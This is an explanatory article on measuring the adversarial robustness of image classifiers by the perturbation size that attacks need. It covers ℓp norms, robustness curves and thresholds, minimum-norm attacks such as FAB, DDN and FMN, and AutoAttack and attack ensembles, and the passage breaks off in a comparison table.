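# Measuring adversarial robustness by the attack strength needed to defeat a classifier

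## Adversarial perturbations, attack size and the attack threshold

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, whose weights (internal numbers) come from training on labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes the classifier misclassify it, and the altered input is an adversarial example. The phenomenon is older than deep learning, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists work from 2004 on fooling spam filters among the early cases. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding that, for every network they studied, an almost invisible change to any image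 could make the network misclassify it.

Neither ordinary accuracy nor testing with random noise reveals this weakness. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% by changing pixels by about 0.06 each, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

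The direction of a change matters a lot, but once an attacker has picked the best direction, only the length is left to measure. The longer the change an attacker needs, the more robust the classifier. Theorists have derived formulas for this length, several of them from the number of dimensions of the data, and experimenters can check them. However, researchers use the word "robustness" for several quantities, and the check only works if theorists and experimenters mean the same one.

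### The attacker and the norms

Any such measurement presupposes a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong answer. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, one with full access to the network and its weights. Few real attackers have that much access, but evaluations assume it because they aim to measure the worst case. Random sampling is a poor way to find that case. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

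The attacker's capability is the permitted perturbation size. An input is a list x of D numbers, and a perturbation is a list δ of changes to them. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number, and four ℓp norms are in common use. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the nonzero entries of δ, the ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any entry. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ on pixel values between 0 and 1, and they concede that no norm matches human perception of similarity perfectly. Carlini and colleagues call norm bounds "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defend their use by arguing that a classifier that fails against small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

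Limiting an attack requires a maximum perturbation size, called the budget, as well as a norm. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budgets are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The denominators come from 8-bit colour, in which each channel takes whole values from 0 to 255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) wrote in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that nobody had given reasons for these choices.

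Sizes in different norms are not interchangeable, but inequalities link them. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, give the chain

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √D · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ D · ‖δ‖∞.

Dividing the last step through by √D gives ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √D · ‖δ‖∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031) permits an ℓ2 length of up to 55.4 × 0.031 ≈ 1.74. The attacker reaches that maximum by changing every number by 8/255. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 also allows the attacker to change one pixel value from 0 to 1, which is far outside the ℓ∞ budget. Robustness to every ℓ2 change up to 1.74 therefore implies robustness to every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255, but robustness to every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ2 changes up to 0.031.

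Because of the factor √D, a fixed ℓ∞ budget also permits a larger ℓ2 length on larger images. On a 320-by-320 colour image, 8/255 permits an ℓ2 length of about 17.4, ten times the CIFAR-10 figure. Anyone comparing attack sizes across dimensions has to state which norm they hold fixed, because a trend in one norm may vanish or reverse in the other.

### The minimal perturbation of one input

Let f(x) be the class that the classifier assigns to x, and y the true class. The minimal perturbation is the shortest change that makes the answer wrong, and its length is

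r(x) = min ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ,

where the second condition keeps the result a legal image. If the classifier already gets x wrong, r(x) = 0. Not everyone counts this way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the minimum as the shortest change that alters the predicted class, right or wrong, so that under their convention a misclassified input has a positive distance as well. For an accurate classifier the difference is small. For one with 60% accuracy it is not.

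Geometrically, under the label-change definition, r(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary, the surface on which the classifier switches from one class to another. In ℓ2 the shortest route meets that surface at a right angle, and *DeepFool*'s successor *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses this as a test: if a perturbation found by an attack is not perpendicular to the boundary, a shorter one may exist. For a linear two-class classifier, which computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and answers according to its sign, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the solution in closed form:

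δ* = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂², with length |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

Neural networks have no such formula, and the exact minimum is usually infeasible to compute. A successful attack gives an upper bound on r(x). A certificate, which is a proof that no change below some length alters the prediction, gives a lower bound.

A classifier can be perfectly accurate and have a tiny r(x) everywhere. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) showed this with a toy problem in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Images of one class contain a vertical line and images of the other a horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the first class and darker by a in the second. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, but the ℓ2 distance to its boundary is only √D · a for images with D pixels, or 0.1 for 2-by-2 images with a = 0.05. The distance is small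 because the classifier relies only on brightness, not the lines, so an attacker only has to cancel the small brightness shift.

### From single inputs to a curve and a threshold

To describe a classifier rather than one input, one needs a summary over a test set of n inputs. Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation up to that size. In the notation of Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, this share is

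ρ(ε) = (1/n) · (number of inputs with r(x) > ε).

The inequality is strict because a perturbation of length exactly r(x) already succeeds. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary, or clean, accuracy. Plotted against ε, it gives the robustness curve, which starts at clean accuracy and can only fall. (Göpfert and colleagues plot the share of errors instead, so their curve rises.)

The common way to estimate one point of the curve is a fixed-budget attack, and the usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD, as used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It works with the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. From a random starting point within ε of the original image, the attack repeats the step

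xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only whether that direction is up or down, and α is the step size. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection Π limits the change in each value to at most ε from the original. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker typically steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that.

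Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their CIFAR-10 results still show that measured accuracy depends on how many steps the attack takes. One network they had trained on PGD examples scored 87.3% on clean images. At ε = 8/255, it kept 50.0% accuracy against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. A high robust accuracy can mean a strong classifier or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues stress that the figure alone does not show which.

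Another weakness of testing at a single attack size is that the ranking of networks can change with the size. Risse and colleagues attacked several CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at three sizes. One network, trained adversarially (on inputs that an attack has perturbed), kept 62% accuracy at 1/255, 32% at 4/255 and 8% at 8/255. Another, trained to minimise a robust form of the loss, kept 57%, 43% and 27%. The first network was more robust at the smallest size but clearly less robust at the other two.

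The attack threshold reads the curve the other way round. Instead of fixing a size and asking for the accuracy, one fixes an accuracy level q and asks for the size:

T(q) = the smallest ε with ρ(ε) ≤ q.

Suppose a test set has ten inputs, with minimal distances 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.4. The robustness curve steps down by ten points at each nonzero distance:

| Permitted size ε | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
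|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Clean accuracy is 90% because the classifier gets only the first input wrong when no perturbation is applied. At size 0.5, it still classifies six of the ten inputs correctly, so robust accuracy is 60%. The median distance is 0.7, halfway between 0.6 and 0.8. The threshold for 10% accuracy is 1.5, the size at which only the last input is still classified correctly.

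The 10% threshold therefore reflects the tougher inputs, and in this example it is more than twice the median. It is also sensitive to how well the attack performs on those inputs. If the attack finds only a perturbation of length 2.0 for the ninth input, where one of length 1.5 exists, the measured threshold rises to 2.0 and the median stays the same. However, a high quantile is better than an average for testing a theorem that guarantees a small perturbation for nearly every input, because the theorem covers tough inputs too.

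Measures of this kind go back to the beginning of the field, when Szegedy and colleagues reported the average distortion needed to bring accuracy down to 0%, as a root-mean-square change per pixel. For MNIST, multiplying by √784 = 28 converts this to ℓ2 length, so their 0.058 for one small network corresponds to roughly 1.6. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran a one-step gradient attack for comparison and took the smallest ε that made the network misclassify 90% of the data. They chose 90% partly because on some datasets the attack never reached 100%, however large they made ε. The 10% threshold in its present form appears in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024). They considered it computationally infeasible to find the exact minimum for each input, so they raised the attack strength until robust accuracy fell to 10%.

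The meaning of a 10% accuracy level depends on the task. Fawzi and colleagues remark that a classifier that gives every input the same answer is immune to perturbation. On ten equally common classes it scores 10%, so its threshold is zero, which seems right. On two equally common classes it scores 50% at every ε, so it never reaches 10% and its threshold is infinite. For images in ten balanced classes, the 10% threshold in ℓ∞ also cannot exceed 0.5. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. A change of exactly 0.5 is already enough. All pictures then look alike, so the classifier can be right about at most one of the ten classes.

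### Directions along the data and away from it

These definitions do not require the perturbed input to resemble real data. Fawzi and colleagues state that x + δ may fall outside the region where data occur, and in high dimensions much of the space lies outside it. For example, most settings of 784 pixel values look like static, and very few look like digits. The usual idealisation is that real data lie on or near a data manifold, a smooth and possibly curved set of much lower dimension than the space around it. The ambient dimension D is the number of input coordinates, the intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and the dimension gap is g = D − d.

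Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension d of two standard datasets by three methods. For MNIST, with D = 784, local principal component analysis gave 38 and two methods based on distances between neighbouring points gave about 13 and 15. For CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072, the same methods gave 9, 28 and 32. The methods disagree on which dataset has the higher intrinsic dimension, but the gap between D and d varies little across the estimates, from 746 to 771 for MNIST and from 3,040 to 3,063 for CIFAR-10.

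The manifold allows a perturbation to be split in two. Suppose first that the manifold is flat, and collect d perpendicular unit vectors along it as the columns of a D × d matrix M. Then

δ_on = M Mᵀ δ and δ_off = (I − M Mᵀ) δ

are the on-manifold part, which runs along the data, and the off-manifold part, which points straight away from it. The two are perpendicular, so Pythagoras applies: ‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ_on‖₂² + ‖δ_off‖₂². The on-manifold share is ‖δ_on‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂². On a curved manifold the same split holds at each point separately, with the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold there, in the role of M. *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement* (2026) estimates that space from the leading d singular vectors of the centred data, that is, the directions in which the data spread most. The split is trustworthy only for perturbations that are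 short compared with the manifold's bends, since a long enough step along the tangent leaves a curved surface.

Haldar and colleagues interpret the two parts by comparing the classifier's boundary with the one a human would draw. Training data constrain the classifier's boundary along the manifold, so the two boundaries should lie close together there, and an on-manifold change that crosses one tends to cross the other. They call such attacks natural because the digit has begun to look like something else. Away from the manifold, the classifier's boundary is extrapolated, and an attacker can cross it without changing the human's answer.

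The on-manifold share of a perturbation is best compared with that of a random direction, which is d/D in expectation. On the estimates above, this is at most 5% for MNIST and about 1% for CIFAR-10, so almost any perturbation is mostly off-manifold. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) describes perturbations built from ordinary gradients as dominated by their off-manifold part, which may be true but does not distinguish them from random ones. An on-manifold share of 3% on CIFAR-10 would mean that the attack moves along the manifold more than a random perturbation does.

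In a two-dimensional example, a linear classifier has weights w = (3, 4) and gives an input a score of 5. The data vary only along the first axis, so D = 2 and d = 1. The attacker has to bring the score down to 0.

- Moving only along the data, each unit of change lowers the score by 3, so the attacker needs 5/3 ≈ 1.67.
- Moving only away from the data, each unit lowers it by 4, so 5/4 = 1.25 is enough.
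- With no constraint, the closed formula gives δ* = −(5/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), whose length is 1.0.

For any linear classifier, the ℓ2 lengths of the unconstrained, on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations obey 1/r² = 1/r_on² + 1/r_off². The unconstrained perturbation is therefore never longer than either restricted one, and its on-manifold share is (r/r_on)². Here that share is 0.6² / 1.0² = 36%, below the 50% that a random direction would average.

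The share also depends on the norm, even for the same classifier and input. The distance formulas of Göpfert and colleagues for linear classifiers give a smallest ℓ∞ perturbation of size 5/7 ≈ 0.71, which moves both coordinates equally, for a share of 50%. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation has size 1.25 and changes only the second coordinate, where the weight is larger, for a share of 0%.

Because the data never vary along the second axis, the second weight adds the same constant to the score of every data point. Setting that weight to 0 and adjusting the constant b to compensate would leave every score on the data, and therefore clean accuracy, unchanged. The unconstrained attacker would then need an attack size of 1.67 instead of 1.0.

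## Searching for the smallest successful perturbation

For a neural network, an attacker has to search for the minimal perturbation, and the length found is only an upper bound on r(x). A poor search therefore always makes the classifier look more robust than it is. When a theorem guarantees that a short perturbation exists, finding one within the guaranteed length agrees with the theorem. But if an attack finds only longer ones, either the theorem does not fit the data or the attack missed the short ones, and it is impossible to tell which from the measurement alone.

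The attacker must find a short perturbation that makes the classifier answer wrongly. Projection can limit the perturbation's length, as in PGD. But the classifier's answer switches abruptly from right to wrong, so it provides no useful gradient for gradient descent.

### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

One way to search for the smallest successful perturbation is to fix the perturbation size, test whether an attack succeeds, and repeat at other sizes. If the sizes are chosen in advance, each run of projected gradient descent (PGD) gives one point on the robustness curve, and the attacker can skip inputs already misclassified at a smaller size.

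Bisection finds a separate perturbation size for each input. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack programs, starts at 1/255 in ℓ∞, doubles the size after each failure and halves it after each success. Once it has one size that fails and one that works, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the two. Suppose the smallest change that works on some image is 5.3/255. The attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. Bisection then tries 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125 (all over 255). After ten runs, the attacker knows that the attack works at 5.3125/255 and fails at 5.25/255.

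Bisection assumes that an attack that succeeds at one size also succeeds at every larger size. This is true of a perfect attack, because the larger permitted set contains the smaller one, but a real attack can succeed at 6/255 and fail at 8/255. The failure at 5.25/255 also doesn't prove that r(x) is larger than 5.25/255, since a better attack might have succeeded there.

### Penalising correct answers

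Carlini and Wagner replace the abrupt condition with a graded one. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit and written z, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. The margin

m = z_y − max z_i (over all classes i other than the true class y)

is positive while the answer is right and negative once it is wrong. In the form that Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) give in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, the attack minimises

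‖δ‖₂² + C · max(m(x + δ), 0).

The constant C weights the penalty for a correct classification against the squared length of the perturbation. For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and score 5, the margin after moving a distance t straight towards the boundary is 5 − 5t, so the attacker minimises t² + C(5 − 5t) up to t = 1. The minimum lies at t = 2.5C. With C = 0.2 the search stops at 0.5, halfway to the boundary, and reaching the boundary requires C of at least 0.4. In a real network, if C is too large, the penalty dominates the steps and the search settles on a longer perturbation than necessary.

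The best value of C differs from image to image. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found best values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. The attacker therefore has to search over C as well as the perturbation, usually in nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps each. On MNIST, this took an average of 54,007 gradient computations.

### Following a linearised boundary

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the closed formula for linear classifiers over and over. At the current point, it replaces each logit with its linear approximation, so that the boundary between the true class y and a rival class l becomes a flat surface at distance

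|z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖_q,

where the norm q is the dual of the attack's own norm p (1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 pairs with itself and ℓ∞ with ℓ1). DeepFool moves to the nearest of these surfaces, recomputes the approximation there, and stops at the first misclassified point.

DeepFool is fast, but it has no step that moves the perturbed image back towards the original. Rony and colleagues attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. DeepFool reduced accuracy to 38.3%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced it to 0.2%.

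*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which adds a pull toward the original image. At each step, FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the nearest flat approximation of the decision boundary, keeping pixel values within the allowed range. It then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, with the original image's projection weighted at most 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the new point fools the network, FAB records it, moves 10% of the way back to the original image, and continues searching.

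A minimum-norm attack such as FAB gives the whole robustness curve in one run, whereas PGD needs a run for each perturbation size. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five sizes, with 100 random starts each, Croce and Hein needed 31,900 seconds for PGD and 12,093 for FAB.

### Adapting the permitted radius

The Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN), by Rony and colleagues, is similar to PGD but adjusts its ℓ2 budget, ε, at each step. After each gradient step, it rescales the perturbation to length ε, then reduces ε by 5% if the perturbed image fools the network and increases it by 5% if not. On MNIST, DDN produced perturbations with a mean length of 1.456 in 100 steps, while the penalty method reached 1.396 with 54,007 gradients. On CIFAR-10, 100 steps of DDN produced slightly shorter perturbations than 36,009 gradients of the penalty method.

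Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their attack, FMN, works as follows:

```
δ ← 0;  ε ← 0;  best ← none (length ∞)
for k = 1, ..., K:
    m ← margin of the network at x + δ
    g ← −∇m                        # direction that lowers the margin
    γ ← γ_K + ½ (γ_0 − γ_K) (1 + cos(πk/K))
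    if m ≥ 0:                      # answer still right
        if best is none:  ε ← ‖δ‖_p + m / ‖g‖_q
        else:             ε ← ε (1 + γ)
    else:                          # answer wrong
        if ‖δ‖_p ≤ ‖best‖_p:  best ← δ
        ε ← min( ε (1 − γ), ‖best‖_p )
    α ← step size, decaying in the same way as γ
    δ ← δ + α g / ‖g‖_2
    δ ← projection of δ onto the set of length at most ε
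    δ ← δ, clipped so that x + δ stays in [0, 1]^D
return best
```

Until the first success, FMN sets ε with the linear distance formula. After that, it moves ε up and down around the boundary by a fraction γ, which shrinks over the run. For example, suppose the margin at distance t along the search direction is 3 − 2t − t², which puts the boundary at 1. Suppose also that γ stays at about 0.3, since it hardly changes in the early steps of a long run, and that every gradient step is long enough to reach the permitted radius.

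| Step | Length of δ | Margin | Result | New ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | right | 0 + 3/2 = 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | −2.25 | wrong, best = 1.50 | 1.50 × 0.7 = 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.05 | −0.20 | wrong, best = 1.05 | 1.05 × 0.7 = 0.735 |
| 4 | 0.735 | 0.99 | right | 0.735 × 1.3 = 0.956 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.18 | right | 0.956 × 1.3 = 1.242 |
| 6 | 1.242 | −1.03 | wrong, no improvement | 1.242 × 0.7 = 0.870 |

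After three steps the best length is within 5% of the minimum, but changes of 30% are too coarse to improve on it. Once γ falls to 0.01, ε changes by 1% at a time and the search can close most of the remaining gap. In a real image space, the gradient steps also turn δ towards better directions, which a one-dimensional example cannot show.

The latest of these attacks, APGD-min, builds on Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. APGD sets its own step size, starting at 2ε and checking progress at intervals. It halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues created APGD-min by giving APGD a variable radius. APGD-min estimates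 the first radius with the linear formula, shrinks it towards the best length after a success, enlarges it after a failure, and scales its steps with the radius.

### Why a weak search overstates robustness

PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the true class. The gradient of this loss is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i (sum over the other classes i).

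When the network is nearly certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Multiplying all logits by a large positive constant can produce this certainty without changing any of the network's answers. With two classes and logits 10 apart, the wrong class's probability, which scales the gradient, is about 0.00005. With logits 100 apart, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent accurately. The attack then has no direction to follow, even if the decision boundary is close.

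An early defence called defensive distillation stopped a standard attack only by accident. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the attack failed because distillation had enlarged the logits. After they scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes, the attack could make the classifier assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a class of the attacker's choice.

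A later case shows how far a reported figure can fall. Pang and colleagues had proposed a new training loss in 2020 and reported that a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with it kept 31.4% accuracy at an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. They had obtained the figure with PGD on their own loss, having found cross-entropy much less effective. Croce and Hein attacked the same network at the same size:

| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
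|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB | none to set | 0.3% |

Rescaling the logits accounts for most of the drop, and the larger step size accounts for most of the rest. FAB needs neither correction because the scale of the logits cancels in its distance formula. Under PGD on the original logits, the 10% threshold appears to be above 8/255, but FAB shows that it is below 8/255.

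Gradients can also be large but point in the wrong direction. Xiao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 network that Cinà and colleagues class as a gradient-obfuscation defence. FAB left the network's accuracy at its clean value of 79.3%, while the two APGD variants tested by Croce and Hein reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%. The Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%.

Giving an attack too few steps has a similar effect. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Rony and colleagues measured a mean ℓ2 perturbation length of 1.58 when they limited the penalty method to 100 steps, and 0.47 when they ran it in full. But extra steps do not always help. With a fixed step size, PGD's loss tends to level off after a few steps at a value that APGD can improve on, so Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of iterations.

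Their remedy is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on cross-entropy.
- APGD on a loss that divides one difference of logits by another, so that their scale cancels. It aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, aimed at the same nine classes.
- The Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks from published defences. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. No single attack was reliable on its own. APGD on cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same network, the Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. Even the most reliable attack, APGD on the rescaled loss, was sometimes more than 10 points worse.

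AutoAttack gives only one point on the robustness curve, so finding a threshold requires repeating the whole procedure at other perturbation sizes.

### Effort as a second axis of strength

An attack's result depends on how much computation it gets. The number of steps is a poor measure of this because some attacks do more computation per step than others. Each step of PGD uses one forward pass to compute the network's logits and one backward pass to compute gradients. Each step of FAB uses two forward passes and one backward pass, and some implementations double the backward passes by computing the gradients of two logits separately. Random restarts and searches over C or ε multiply the total.

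Cinà and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the network as a query. They wrap the network in a program that counts queries and limits each attack to 2,000 per image, or about 1,000 PGD steps. Beyond the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish running without making further progress. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because some attack programs return only their last one.

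A network's measured threshold thus depends on the query budget. If the attacker keeps the best result so far, the threshold never rises as the budget grows, and most of the decrease tends to come early. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Pintor and colleagues found that FMN needed only 28 forward passes to come within 10% of its final ℓ2 length, though on a comparable MNIST network it needed 94. An attack that is stuck at a larger perturbation than necessary also levels off, so a flat curve does not prove that the attack has found the minimum.

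### Grading the attacks

To grade an attack, one would like to compare its perturbations with the true minima. Since these are unknown, Cinà and colleagues compare it with the best result from a large pool. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. For each input they kept the shortest perturbation that any attack had found. Scionis and colleagues call the robustness curve built from these per-input bests the attack frontier, and the resulting grade the attack optimality index:

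index(a) = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A_a) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A_best).

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. A_a and A_best are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the pool's best result on every input scores 1, and one that finds no successful perturbation up to ε₀ scores 0.

Suppose the pool's best distances are those of the ten inputs in the earlier example, which run from 0 to 2.4. Clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 2.4, so the first term is 2.16. The area under the frontier equals the mean distance, 0.85. If an attack finds a distance of 2.0 instead of 1.5 for the ninth input and matches the pool on the others, its area is 0.90. Its index is (2.16 − 0.90) / (2.16 − 0.85) = 0.96, but its 10% threshold is a third too large. The index averages over all inputs, so a high index does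 not guarantee an accurate threshold.

The best attacks on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.2% in ℓ1, 92.9% in ℓ2 and 97.6% in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, DDN tied for first with APGD, a fixed-budget attack that Cinà and colleagues ran with bisection, so repeating a good fixed-budget attack can be as effective as a minimum-norm search. The implementation also had a large effect on the scores. In ℓ1, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while a version in another library scored 26% because it made five random starts at each perturbation size and ran out of queries before trying smaller ones.

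### Combining attacks under a query budget

No single attack reached 100%, so the pool's best perturbations come from different attacks on different inputs. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks for an ensemble, but only at a single perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues choose attacks to approximate the frontier along the whole curve.

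A greedy algorithm built an ensemble from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN and APGD-min, each capped at 1,000 queries per run. Most of the attacks could also start from random points, and all could target particular wrong classes. The algorithm began with no attacks and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever run raised the average index most per added query. The ensemble was recorded at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so its measured distances can only stay the same or shrink.

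The ensembles were built on 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and tested on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network. To compare whole curves, AutoAttack was run at ten perturbation sizes and the points were joined with straight lines. Robust accuracy was also compared at the usual benchmark sizes, which for CIFAR-10 are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. The table gives how many of the 13 held-out networks the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on.

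| Norm | Index, 4,000 | Index, 8,000 | Index, 12,000 | Benchmark size, 4,000 | Benchmark size, 8,000 | Benchmark size, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest in ℓ2, where the largest ensemble found robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack did at the benchmark perturbation size. In ℓ1 the ensemble's figure was 0.6 points lower, while in ℓ∞ AutoAttack's was 0.2 points lower. AutoAttack used from 192 to 6,691 queries on the held-out networks in ℓ∞, with the most queries on the most robust networks.

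The comparison of whole curves somewhat favours the ensembles, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and that pool does not include AutoAttack's Square Attack. Where the true curve is convex, the straight lines between AutoAttack's ten points also lie above it, which makes AutoAttack look weaker. In ℓ∞ the two scores usually differ by less than half a percentage point, so these choices could affect the count. The paper also uses the ensembles to rank defences by their whole curves.

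At 12,000 queries, the ensembles' mean index on the held-out networks was 98.9% in ℓ1 and 99.6% in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so the ensembles nearly matched the pool's best results. It remains unknown how close those results are to the true minimum. If every attack in the pool shares a weakness, they can all score well and still find perturbations much larger than the minimum. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool, which contains only gradient-based attacks, does not faithfully test defences that obscure their gradients.

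The result can depend heavily on which attacks are in the pool. On one MNIST network trained for provable robustness, Pintor and colleagues measured median ℓ2 perturbation lengths of 2.97 with FAB, 1.61 with a boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues, 0.94 with FMN and 0.79 with DDN. Without FMN and DDN, the smallest median from any one attack would have been about twice as large, and no one could have detected the overestimate from the index alone. Exact verification can find the true minimum, but only for small networks.

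## Turning measured distances into a robustness score

An attack on a test set gives one distance per input. Ranking classifiers or comparing them with a formula requires reducing these distances to a single number. Researchers use several such numbers, and the choice can change which of two classifiers ranks higher.

### Summaries of one curve

Robust accuracy at a fixed size and the attack threshold T(q) each take one point from the robustness curve. The median distance is nearly the same as T(50%). Fawzi and colleagues define robustness as the mean distance to the decision boundary. They contrast it with the margin of a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), which is the smallest distance over the training points.

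Scionis and colleagues use the area under the robustness curve, which turns out to be the mean in another form. Let the distances be r₁ to rₙ. Input i adds 1/n to the curve at every size below rᵢ and nothing from there on, so it adds rᵢ/n to the area. Summing over the inputs gives

∫₀^∞ ρ(ε) dε = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

In the earlier ten-input example, the area is the sum of the rectangles, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 + … + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.85. The ten distances add up to 8.5, so their mean is also 0.85. If the integration stops at some size E, each distance counts for at most E, and the area is the mean of min(rᵢ, E).

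We call the classifier in that example A. A hypothetical classifier B has distances 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on the same inputs.

| Summary | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% | A |
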